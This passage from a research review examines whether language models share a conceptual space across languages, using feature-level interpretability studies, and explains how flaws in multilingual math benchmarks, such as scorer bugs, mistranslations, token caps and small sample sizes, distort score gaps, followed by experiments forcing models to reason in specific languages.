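Each direction d is called a feature, and its coefficient z measures how active it is. For any given state, nearly all the coefficients are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. Suppose a state is written as 4 × "opposite" + 3 × "small" + 2 × "French". A researcher could set "French" to 0 and "Chinese" to 2, convert the sum back into a state, and let the model continue.

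In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made edits of this kind to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This tool is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the model's layers compute, so that researchers can trace how features affect one another. They had the model complete the sentence *The opposite of "small" is "* in English, French and Chinese, and traced the features behind each answer. They then tested the traced routes by editing features in the model itself.

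The routes were much alike. Features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite are active whatever the language, and together they activate features for largeness. In parallel, other features register the language of the text, for instance from its opening quotation mark, and steer the output towards "large" in that language. Lindsey and colleagues swapped each of the three parts separately:

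| Part swapped | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" | "Synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" | "Hot" features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the text | Features for another language | The same answer in the new language |

The first two swaps are hard to reconcile with separate spaces, because features taken from English text produced correct French and Chinese answers. But the languages overlapped only partly. Of 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were among the influential ones on all three. The synonym swap changed the answer only when features were set to about four times their natural strength, although that threshold was similar in all three languages.

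English has a special position at the output. The features for largeness connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their French or Chinese equivalents, which rely more on additional features for saying "large" in a particular language. The English quotation mark promotes the English word partly by suppressing features that would otherwise hold it back and promote its equivalents in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues describe a multilingual representation "in which English is the default output".

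This would explain the English answers to blended facts and much of what the logit lens shows. The lens skips the later layers, so it will return English if the shared features' strongest direct connections are to English words, even though the features respond to every language.

The study is a set of worked examples, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also doesn't explain how attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, selects which tokens to draw from. One crucial step in this example, from "opposite" to "large", seems to depend on that selection. As a broader check, the researchers compared the features that were active on paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. Overlap was high in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers, consistent with the three phases that lens studies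 found. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, most noticeably between languages with different scripts.

### Does script divide the shared space?

If features represent meaning, changing the alphabet of a sentence should leave most of them alone. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found the opposite for one class of features. They looked for individual neurons and autoencoder features tied to particular languages. For each one, they estimated how often it was active in each language and computed the entropy of that distribution:

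H = −[sum of p(l) × log p(l) over all languages l]

A low H means the activity is concentrated in one or a few languages. They then converted sentences in Hindi, Chinese and other languages to the Latin alphabet and identified the language-specific units again. To compare two sets of units, they divided the number of units in both sets by the number in at least one, which gives 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no units in common. The overlap between native-script and romanised text was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. Shuffling the words of a sentence made much less difference, and the overlap for Chinese, Japanese and Thai often stayed above 0.7.

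Interventions on Llama-3.2-1B showed that some of these neurons control its output language. The model switched to fluent English when neurons active for Hindi in its own script, but not for romanised Hindi, were set to their average values for English. Removing the Hindi neurons that survived word shuffling multiplied the model's perplexity on Hindi text (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) by 2.8, compared with 1.06 for randomly chosen neurons.

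Verma and colleagues conclude that these models don't merge languages into a single internal language. But their measure selects units that respond to some languages and not others, so it will miss features that represent meaning in all of them. The finding concerns how a model keeps track of a language, and it is compatible with concepts being shared across languages.

Romanised Hindi also differs from ordinary Hindi in more than its script, because automatic conversion produces text in a form that models have rarely been trained on. Serbian is a fairer test because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one into the other without loss. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared autoencoder features for 30 sentences in five Gemma 3 models. Features for the same sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated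 sentences. Paraphrases in the same script overlapped slightly less, at about 0.54. Overlap between scripts rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while overlap between unrelated sentences fell.

In a follow-up with 300 sentences, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) varied one property at a time in the largest Gemma 3:

| What differs between the two texts | Average feature overlap |
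|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English sentence and paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning (unrelated English and Russian) | 0.13 |

Shared meaning therefore raises the overlap from 0.13 to 0.39 even when nothing on the surface matches. But shared features do not work equally well across languages and scripts. Karne tested features that had a topic label and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features failed to respond to the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as to English rewordings, and they failed more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script.

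### Features inside written reasoning

Neither of Karne's studies altered a model's states, and overlap alone doesn't show that a model uses a feature the same way in two languages. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether models do this, using reasoning traces from five small models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) that solved grade-school problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each problem, they took the features active in both of two languages, replaced those features' values in one trace with the values from the other, and measured how much the prediction at the end of the reasoning changed.

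How much the languages shared depended mainly on the model. In Gemma 3, 87–96% of the active features were common to two languages. In two Qwen3 models, the share rose from 11–15% in the earliest layers tested to 50–62% in the deepest. It was 1–17% in Phi-3 and 4–6% in Llama 3.2. Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 also solved the fewest problems in all six languages, about 60 of 250 each, so their autoencoders had the least training data. Some of the difference between models could therefore come from the autoencoders.

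Swapping in values from the same problem in another language usually disturbed the model less than using values from a different problem, so the shared features carry some information about the problem itself. Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second kind of autoencoder, with an added incentive to assign similar features to the same problem in every language. This made the features more similar across languages at almost every layer. It also made the values easier to interchange at all 25 Qwen layers tested, but at only 7 of 17 in Llama and none of 16 in Gemma. Similar features are not always interchangeable, so overlap scores such as Karne's can't establish interchangeability on their own.

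If the features behind good mathematical reasoning exist in every language but are weaker in some, strengthening them should help. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, tried this with Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. They collected problems that a model solved in English but failed in, say, Korean, and looked for features that were prominent in the English traces and never in the Korean ones. They discarded the most common half, which tended to reflect general habits of writing. While the model reasoned in Korean, they added each remaining feature in proportion to how much more active it was in correct English traces. They scored the result as the share of the gap that it closed:

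recovery = (steered accuracy − original accuracy) / (English accuracy − original accuracy)

On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, Gemma 2 scored 49.2% in Korean and 56.9% in English. Steering raised the Korean score to 52.4%, which closed 42% of the gap. On average, steering closed 25–33% of the gap for Gemma 2 on two mathematics benchmarks, with either English or Spanish as the source language. Individual results across both models ranged from 1% to 69%, and gains on psychology questions were mostly smaller. The outputs mostly stayed in the target language.

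The controls support part of the explanation:

| Gemma 2 on MATH500 | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without steering | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Adding the selected features | 49.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Adding random features | 47.8% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| English accuracy after suppressing the features selected for each language | 54.0% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| English accuracy after suppressing random features | 55.2% | 55.1% | 55.5% |

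For Vietnamese, random features did slightly better than the selected ones, and the Thai gain was only about three problems out of 311. The selection also relied on which benchmark problems the model had got right, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new problems. Suppression gives more consistent evidence. Removing the selected features always lowered English accuracy more than removing random ones did, although the difference was only about one point for the Thai set.

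Of the 28 features selected for Korean, 25 were active in both languages. One of these, which responded to words about what is needed, had a peak activation of 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean. This fits Song and colleagues' view that the model has the relevant mechanisms but uses them less in Korean.

### How the three hypotheses compare

The view that models process each language fully separately is the hardest of the three to defend, because it can't explain why a concept averaged over five languages translates better, or why English features for "hot" yield the right opposite in Chinese. Models do process languages differently when they read text in and write it out. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* traces unintended switches between languages to two interacting processes, one that maintains the intended language and another that represents meaning. But models don't seem to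 handle even grammar wholly in the language of the text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence that models use the same internal circuit where English and Chinese rely on the same grammatical process.

It is harder to tell whether the space is English-centred or neutral, partly because "English-centred" can describe either the concepts or how the model turns them into words. The blended facts and the features for largeness are both good evidence of an English bias at the output. The evidence that the concepts themselves are English comes mainly from steering, where English may simply provide cleaner vectors. Song and colleagues' results also fit that explanation. On grade-school problems, Spanish features raised Gemma 2's accuracy in Thai from 78.4% to 82.4%, the same gain as with English features. English features did better on MATH500, but the overall pattern suggests that a language's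 features are useful when the language is well represented in the training data.

Studies that vary the training data also point to a shared space. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models with different ratios of English to other languages and found that multilingual models process equivalent queries in different languages through consistent internal circuits. Altering a small set of language features in the final layers changed the output language. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* compared small models, each trained on a single language, and found that their internal states were more similar than their common architecture could explain. The similarity was greater for related languages and for models with more training data. Some of the common structure therefore seems to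 come from what people write about, regardless of language.

The best-supported account is that models represent concepts in a space largely shared across languages, but produce English words from it more easily. The space may still favor English in a model like Llama-2, because its training text was nine-tenths English and could have shaped which concepts the model has and what it associates with them. None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would be to remove only the English-specific part of a model's middle-layer states while it solves a multi-step problem in Swahili and see whether its accuracy falls.

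## Multilingual reasoning benchmarks and what their scores measure

Researchers usually compare a model's reasoning across languages by giving it the same questions in each language and counting the right answers. If a model solves 95% of a set of problems in English and 85% in Swahili, the ten-point gap may come from the model, which might misread Swahili or reason less well after reading it. The gap may also come from bad translations, a token limit, a scoring program that misreads the answers, or chance.

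### How the tests are built

The most familiar test is MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math). *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced it as a set of 250 English word problems, manually translated into ten other languages, including German, Chinese, Telugu and Swahili. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to calculate her daily earnings. In 2022, PaLM averaged 55%. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 89.3%, and *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) described the test as saturated.

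Newer tests are harder. For XReasoning, Qi and colleagues combined MGSM with AIME competition problems and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for a total of 370 questions in 11 languages. GPT-4o-mini translated the AIME and GPQA questions. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 500 problems in 18 languages, sorted into four levels of 125 that range from school problems to olympiads and research mathematics. GPT-4o drafted most of the translations, and language experts corrected them. The experts found content errors in 20% of the Swahili drafts at the two hardest levels, but in no more than 1.6% of the French drafts at any level.

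PolyMath's overall score gives harder levels more weight:

score = (low + 2 × medium + 4 × high + 8 × top) / 15

The top level counts for more than half of the score and the lowest for one fifteenth. A model could score 60 points lower on the school problems at the lowest level in some language and lose only 4 points overall.

In *PLURAMATH*, Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026) translated the same problems into 18 more languages, from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 native speakers. Native speakers checked draft translations from systems such as DeepL and Gemini, revising all 500 problems in Uzbek and Kazakh but fewer than ten in Hindi.

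Two other tests use multiple-choice exam questions. Global-MMLU adapts MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and MMLU-ProX adapts a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) reports that two professional translators per language checked the quality of 280 questions in each of 15 languages.

| Test | Languages | Questions per language | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
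| MGSM | 11 | 250 | People |
| Global-MMLU | 42 | About 14,000 | Machines and people |
| MMLU-ProX | 29 | About 11,800 | Language models, with expert checks |
| XReasoning | 11 | 370 | GPT-4o-mini, and people for the MGSM part |
| PolyMath | 18 | 500 | Mostly GPT-4o, with expert correction |
| PluraMath | 18 others | 500 | Translation systems, with native-speaker checks |

The tests share a lot of material. PolyMath's lowest level comes entirely from MGSM. AIME problems appear in XReasoning, PolyMath and MMATH, a set of 374 problems in ten languages that *LANG* (2026) uses. An error in one test can therefore spread to others. Hämmerl and colleagues found a German PolyMath problem in which someone works "35 weeks per week". Another German problem made no sense, and neither did the Czech version they had translated from it for PluraMath.

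### Why French looked harder than Swahili

In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) ran MGSM on eleven models with default settings. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored lowest in French. A lack of training text can't explain the low French scores, because models are trained on far more French than Swahili.

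The main cause was the scoring program. It deleted commas and treated every full stop as a decimal point, so it read 2.000, a way of writing two thousand in French, as 2. After the researchers fixed this, GPT-5's French score rose to 90.0%. Correcting the questions added another 8.4 points. Some translations had changed the problem. For example, one English question asked how many girls were not in the girl scouts, but the German version asked how many were.

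| MGSM accuracy, original → corrected | English | French | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 80.0 → 98.4 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 92.4 → 99.6 | 95.2 → 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 → 99.6 | 82.4 → 98.8 | 90.4 → 98.8 | 92.8 → 99.2 | 94.4 → 99.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 88.4 → 100.0 | 95.6 → 99.2 | 93.6 → 98.4 | 93.2 → 98.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.6 → 99.6 | 84.4 → 97.6 | 82.4 → 94.8 | 88.4 → 98.0 | 75.6 → 81.2 |
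| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4 → 100.0 | 86.8 → 98.0 | 45.2 → 91.2 | 85.6 → 93.6 | 86.4 → 91.6 |

Gemma's Bengali score more than doubled, mainly because the original program couldn't read Bengali numerals.

After the corrections, each of the three strongest models scored within 2 points of its best language in all 11 languages. MGSM no longer distinguishes these models from one another or shows meaningful differences between languages within each model. It still shows gaps between languages in smaller models, such as the 18 points between English and Swahili for gpt-oss-20b.

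The near-perfect scores result partly from the method. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and repeated this or reworded the questions until models could solve them. This would remove some questions that were merely difficult along with the faulty ones. But the French number format and the missing "not" were real errors, and they account for much of the apparent language gap.

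Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found the same kind of fault in their own scorer for Greek. It read 114.200 (one hundred and fourteen thousand two hundred) as 114.2, and 3,5 (three and a half) as 35. The first error marks correct answers wrong, and the second can give credit for a wrong answer. On one model's mathematics answers, the scorer wrongly rejected five correct answers out of 1,100, or less than half a percentage point. The effect grows with the number of answers that follow Greek conventions, so a model can lose points for formatting numbers correctly in Greek.

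Scorers can also misread multiple-choice answers. An early version of the Greek scorer treated the last option mentioned in a response as the answer, which penalised models that gave their answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. On one set of questions, this gave a fine-tuned model a spurious lead of 29.8 points.

The choice of translator can also favour some models. The unmodified Qwen model in the Greek study scored 95.6% on problems that people had translated and 90.7% on machine translations of other problems from the same source. Its fine-tuned versions did slightly better on the machine translations. The same commercial model family produced both those translations and the training traces, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the fine-tuned versions had adapted to its style of Greek.

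### Misunderstanding the question or reasoning less well

In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) divided answering a question into understanding it, reasoning, and writing the answer. They tested Qwen3-4B and several other open models in ten languages. The models could reason in any language, and their traces were mostly in English.

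To measure misunderstanding, they began the model's trace with the correct English version of the question. To catch errors in the final reply, they took the answer from the trace instead. If S(0) is the original accuracy, S(U) the accuracy with the English version, S(T) the accuracy with the answer from the trace, and S(UT) the accuracy with both changes, then

understanding = ½ × [ (S(U) − S(0)) + (S(UT) − S(T)) ]

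answer writing = ½ × [ (S(T) − S(0)) + (S(UT) − S(U)) ]

Averaging the two differences accounts for any interaction between the changes. Kang and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap between a language and the best-performing one to reasoning.

On PolyMath's lowest level, Qwen3-4B scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili, a gap of 67.2 points. Its Swahili score rose to 88.0% with the English version of each problem, to 31.7% when the answer was taken from its reasoning trace, and to 90.1% with both changes. Failures in understanding the problem therefore account for 58.6 points of the gap, failures in writing the answer for 2.3, and failures in reasoning for the remaining 6.4. In one Swahili problem, the model wrote "This is confusing" and then ignored a condition about a bad orange.

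| Qwen3-4B accuracy on PolyMath | English | German | Thai | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low level | 96.5 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 69.9 | 29.3 |
| Low level, with the English version | 95.2 | 89.6 | 92.0 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| Medium level | 74.7 | 70.9 | 67.7 | 64.8 | 45.6 |
| Medium level, with the English version | 74.7 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 67.5 |
| High level | 53.9 | 51.2 | 45.3 | 40.8 | 28.8 |
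| High level, with the English version | 54.9 | 51.2 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 50.4 |

Oddly, the model did better in Swahili on university-level exercises than on school problems. A likely explanation is that school problems are almost all words, while a model that reads Swahili badly can still read the formulas in more advanced exercises. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary language makes up 97% of the text at the low level and 44% at the medium level, where formulas supply much of the rest. The pattern also supports the conclusion that misunderstanding causes most of the Swahili gap.

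The method works less well for German, where understanding explains only about 2 points of the 8.5-point gap. Kang and colleagues would assign the rest to reasoning, but they never measured reasoning directly, and the low-level problems come from MGSM, which contains faulty translations. When a question is mistranslated, the method counts the gain as better understanding if the model follows the supplied English version, and the loss as weaker reasoning if it follows the faulty German. Correcting the MGSM questions raised GPT-5's German score by 6 points, so test errors could account for most of a gap this size. They couldn't account for the Swahili result, because all of Peter and colleagues' corrections together raised Swahili scores by only 3 to 7 points.

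Understanding also matters less for some models. On the low level, gpt-oss-20b averaged 91% of its best-language accuracy, and the English version raised that only to 94%.

### Token limits

Hämmerl and colleagues provide some of the most recent scores by language, including results for GPT-5.4. They capped each response at 2,000 tokens, which is very little for olympiad problems. In English, Qwen3-235B solved 92.8% of the low-level problems, 3.2% of the medium-level problems, and none at the two highest levels. Its overall score was 6.6. Wang and colleagues had reported 54.6 for the thinking version of the same model in April 2025, the best result on PolyMath at the time. The token cap is a likelier cause of the lower scores than the one Hämmerl and colleagues suggest, which is that they allowed only one attempt per problem. Their reviewers found that models often ran out of tokens.

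GPT-5.4 averaged 16.2 on four high-resource languages and 15.7 on the 18 new ones, so the language of the question made little difference. But its responses averaged only 317 and 371 tokens respectively, and it failed most of the harder problems in every language. When the English score is this low, scores in other languages can't be much lower. GPT-5.4 might still do better in some languages than others if it reasoned at length.

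Across all 27 models, the average gap between the high-resource and new languages was 2.15 points. It was smallest for Greek and Polish, at 0.67, and largest for Amharic and Chuvash, at 4.86.

A token limit can also create a gap in scores, because Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested. A model that reasons in English before answering a Greek question avoids most of these extra tokens. A tight limit therefore favours models that switch to English over models that keep reasoning in the user's language.

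### How much of a difference is chance

Even with a perfect translation and scorer, a score depends on which questions the test happens to contain. If a model has accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is

√( p × (1 − p) / n )

The AIME part of XReasoning has 60 questions, and the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Qi and colleagues tested averaged about 26% on it when the prompt merely asked for a reasoning language. For a single question language at that accuracy,

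√( 0.26 × 0.74 / 60 ) = 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 15% to 37%. One question is worth 1.7 points, so a language that scores 29% and one that scores 26% differ by about two questions.

If each language had its own set of 60 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, and a gap would have to reach roughly 16 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Because the questions are the same in every language, a paired comparison is more precise. It uses only the questions that the model gets right in one language and wrong in the other. Suppose it solves seven problems only in French and four only in German. French leads by three questions, or 5 points, and the standard error of that lead is

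√( [11/60 − (3/60)²] / 60 ) = 0.055

The lead is smaller than its standard error, so it is not evidence that the model does better in French. Running each question several times averages out some of the randomness in the model's responses, but it doesn't make the 60 questions more representative. Comparing many languages also raises the risk of a false positive. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

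Larger tests reduce sampling error. On 250 questions at 98% accuracy, the standard error is 0.9 points. That is still large enough to account for most of the remaining differences on the corrected MGSM, but sampling error can't plausibly explain Qwen3-4B's 67-point gap in Swahili.

The random seed used in training adds further noise to comparisons between separately trained models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model three times, changing only the seed, and its accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 76.4%. That 7.7-point spread is larger than their sampling error of ±3.4 points, so a single training run would have been poor evidence of a small improvement.

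### What an answer score leaves out

Most benchmarks score only the final answer because a program can easily compare a number such as 18 with the reference answer, whatever language the model reasons in. Judging a Telugu trace takes a reader who knows Telugu and can follow the mathematics. A correct answer therefore gets the same score whether the trace is in Telugu or English, and whether the reasoning is sound or muddled.

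In the Greek study, an unmodified model scored 77.2% on 1,000 questions and wrote none of its reasoning traces in Greek. Its fine-tuned versions nearly always reasoned in Greek, and the best of them scored 76.5%. Despite the similar scores, a Greek speaker who knows no English could follow only the fine-tuned model's reasoning.

Some researchers measure the trace separately. Qi and colleagues report the language matching rate, which is the share of traces in the requested language. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models kept to the language of the question less often than other models, especially in their traces. Neither measure covers the quality of the reasoning. Hämmerl and colleagues had people read a small sample of traces, which were less coherent in the new languages than in the high-resource ones. They also cite a study by Ovalle and colleagues of 65,000 traces on Global-MMLU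 questions. The reasoning failed to support the answer at least twice as often in non-Latin scripts as in Latin scripts. In low-resource languages, models often reached the right answer through an incoherent trace.

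## Experiments that force a model to reason in a given language

Translating a benchmark changes the language of the questions, but the model usually still reasons in English. To measure the effect of the reasoning language, researchers have to make the same model reason about the same question in different languages. Language forcing does this without retraining the model.

### Ways to force a language

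The simplest method is to tell the model which language to reason in. Qi and colleagues put a request such as *Por favor, siempre piensa en español* ("Please always think in Spanish") before each problem. This changes little besides the reasoning language, but the model may not follow the instruction. In the Greek study, Kirouane and Petrocheilos told a model fine-tuned on Greek traces to reason in English, and none of its 1,000 traces were in English.

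A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) used one that said "You must think and answer only in", followed by the name of the chosen language. This prompt changes the language of both the trace and the answer, so either change could affect the score.

A stronger method is to write the first words of the trace for the model. Qi and colleagues inserted a translation of "By request, I will start thinking in Spanish" just after the marker that opens the trace. The model then tends to continue in the same language.

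The prefix also puts words in the trace that the model might not have chosen. Reasoning models don't normally begin with "By request", and the machine-translated Japanese version reads more like "if requested". *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) used more natural openings, just "D'accord," for French and "Sawa," for Swahili. More of the traces matched the language of the question, but accuracy still fell, especially in low-resource languages.

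Masking controls every token. Before each choice, the software rules out all tokens outside an allowed set and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

P(t) = exp(z(t)) / [sum of exp(z(s)) over allowed tokens s]

Over thousands of tokens, masking everything outside a target script can take a trace far from anything the model would normally write. For example, if a model gives 90% to "so", 3% to the Russian *значит*, 1% to *поэтому* and the rest to other non-Cyrillic tokens, allowing only Cyrillic raises *значит* to 75%. A mask based on script also can't separate French from English, and a strict Cyrillic mask would remove the x and y of algebra. Neither Qi nor Yong used masking.

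### The trade-off in six models

Qi and colleagues tested four models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and two models from Skywork-OR1, another open series. They asked each question in 11 languages and requested a reasoning trace in each of the 11, for 121 combinations. They compared the instruction alone with the instruction plus the prefix.

The program langdetect identified the language of each trace. It was trained on Wikipedia text, so it can misjudge text that mixes languages or is full of formulas. Native speakers checked traces that should have been in Japanese but that langdetect had labelled Chinese, and they agreed with the label every time. This check could only catch Japanese text mislabelled as Chinese.

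In this table, each cell gives the percentage with the instruction alone and then with the prefix added:

| Model | AIME, matching | AIME, accuracy | GPQA, accuracy | MGSM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 49.0 → 86.6 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 10.5 → 6.9 | 28.6 → 21.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 48.5 → 90.7 | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 40.9 → 95.9 | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
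| R1-Distill-32B | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 27.6 → 84.1 | 31.2 → 17.2 | 26.6 → 23.4 | 57.3 → 51.7 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

The prefix raised the language matching rate in every case. All six models became less accurate on AIME and GPQA, the two hard tests. On MGSM, every model except R1-Distill-32B became less accurate, and that model already reasoned in the requested language 94% of the time without the prefix.

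These averages understate how much accuracy falls when a trace changes language, because they include traces that didn't change. For R1-Distill-32B on AIME, the prefix moved about 52% of the traces into the requested language, and overall accuracy fell by 8.5 points. If the prefix had no effect on the other traces, accuracy on the ones that switched fell by about 16 points (8.5 / 0.52).

Qi and colleagues also used an English version of the prefix. Even with it, English traces had the highest accuracy, whatever the language of the question, so the prefix itself can't explain the whole loss in accuracy.

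Qi and colleagues' results only loosely support their claim that larger models lose less accuracy. On AIME, the R1 models lost 9.1 points at 7 billion parameters, 12.8 at 14 billion and 8.5 at 32 billion. On GPQA, the larger Skywork model lost 13.8 points and the smaller one 3.2.

How well a model follows the instruction depends on more than how much text the language has. Without the prefix, R1-Distill-32B wrote about 96% of its AIME traces in the requested language when that language was Russian, but only about 4% when it was French and 3% when it was Swahili. The full-size R1 also thought in English when Qi and colleagues asked for French.

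### Fine-tuning on 100 or 250 examples

Qi and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to translate mathematics problems, with solutions written by R1, into Japanese, Thai and Telugu. They fine-tuned R1-Distill-7B separately on each language, using only 100 or 250 examples, and then asked each fine-tuned model for traces in the language it was trained on, again with questions in all 11 languages.

| Trace language | Examples | AIME, matching | AIME, accuracy | MGSM, matching | MGSM, accuracy |
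|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0 | 41.5% | 14.6% | 58.6% | 50.7% |
| | 100 | 76.4% | 4.9% | 64.8% | 46.4% |
| | 250 | 65.0% | 9.0% | 77.9% | 42.9% |
| Thai | 0 | 29.1% | 18.6% | 71.5% | 47.9% |
| | 100 | 99.6% | 4.6% | 97.6% | 36.7% |
| | 250 | 91.9% | 8.0% | 98.3% | 45.5% |
| Telugu | 0 | 15.8% | 24.3% | 94.6% | 31.7% |
| | 100 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 99.6% | 5.5% |
| | 250 | 100.0% | 0.8% | 99.9% | 7.8% |

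The fall in Telugu AIME accuracy from 24.3% to 0.2% is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning in Telugu, because the untrained model wrote few of its AIME traces in Telugu and got most of its right answers in other languages. The MGSM results are more informative because the model was already reasoning in Telugu 95% of the time before fine-tuning, and accuracy still fell from 31.7% to 5.5%. A change of language can't explain that drop, so the fine-tuning must have damaged the model's reasoning, perhaps because the translations were poor or because the new traces ran past the limit of about 16,000 tokens.

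The partial recovery in Japanese is also misleading, because the model improved largely where it stopped reasoning in Japanese. With 250 examples instead of 100, AIME accuracy on German questions rose from 6.7% to 20.5%, but the share of those traces in Japanese fell from 73% to 28%. The only encouraging result was for Thai on MGSM. With 250 examples, the model reasoned in Thai 98% of the time and was only 2.4 points less accurate than before.

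### English traces that quote the question

Yong and colleagues studied s1, a series of models made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on only 1,000 English reasoning examples. They first tested whether longer English reasoning helps the models answer MGSM questions in other languages. Raising the reasoning limit from 500 to 8,000 tokens increased average accuracy by 9.4 points for the 14-billion-parameter model but only 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Models with at least 3 billion parameters benefited consistently. This probably explains why *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had found little benefit outside English.

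The 14-billion-parameter s1 model averaged 81% on MGSM, compared with 72.7% for R1-Distill-32B. Most of the difference came from Swahili, where s1 scored 57.2% and R1-Distill-32B scored 38.0%, and Telugu, where they scored 58.0% and 14.4%. Yong and colleagues think that training on DeepSeek's 800,000 English and Chinese examples made its models lose ability in low-resource languages. If so, some of the accuracy loss that Qi and colleagues measured comes from how DeepSeek trained these models.

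When not forced to reason in a particular language, s1 reasoned mainly in English. In its traces for Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese questions, Yong and colleagues found that at least 92.5% of the sentences were entirely in English. In most of the others, s1 quoted a phrase from the question and then worked out its meaning in English, a pattern the researchers call "quote-and-think".

In one Japanese question, a robe takes two rolls of blue fibre and half as much white. The model quoted the phrase about the white fibre, checked whether その ("that") referred to the blue fibre, and concluded that the robe needed one white roll. It also worked through how a different Japanese wording would have changed the problem. English-pivoted reasoning can therefore keep returning to the original text, which would be impossible if the model translated the question once and discarded it. The model probably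 learned to do this from its training data, since 68% of the English examples also quote phrases in this way.

### What forcing cost s1

Yong and colleagues then forced s1 to reason in the language of each MGSM question. Their baseline used the same forcing methods to request English, so both conditions had an added prompt and prefix. They also tried letting the model finish reasoning in English and then adding "Wait" in the target language to make it continue. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they found:

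| Method | Accuracy, high-resource | Accuracy, low-resource | Traces in the requested language, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reasoning | 91.2% | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| Translated "Wait" | 91.3% | 81.7% | 0.2% |
| System prompt | 90.3% | 79.3% | 6.2% |
| Prefix and "Wait" | 91.3% | 75.7% | 90.7% |
| All combined | 90.5% | 73.4% | 96.6% |

In high-resource languages, forcing the model to reason in a given language barely reduced accuracy. In the four low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai), the methods that preserved accuracy were the ones that failed to change the reasoning language. With all methods combined, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 58.4% in Swahili but only from 91.6% to 89.2% in Thai.

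Yong and colleagues also ran the 14-billion-parameter model on every pairing of question language and reasoning language. Four of the 121 results separate the effect of the question from that of the trace:

| | English trace | Swahili trace |
|---|---|---|
| English question | 94.4% | 84.0% |
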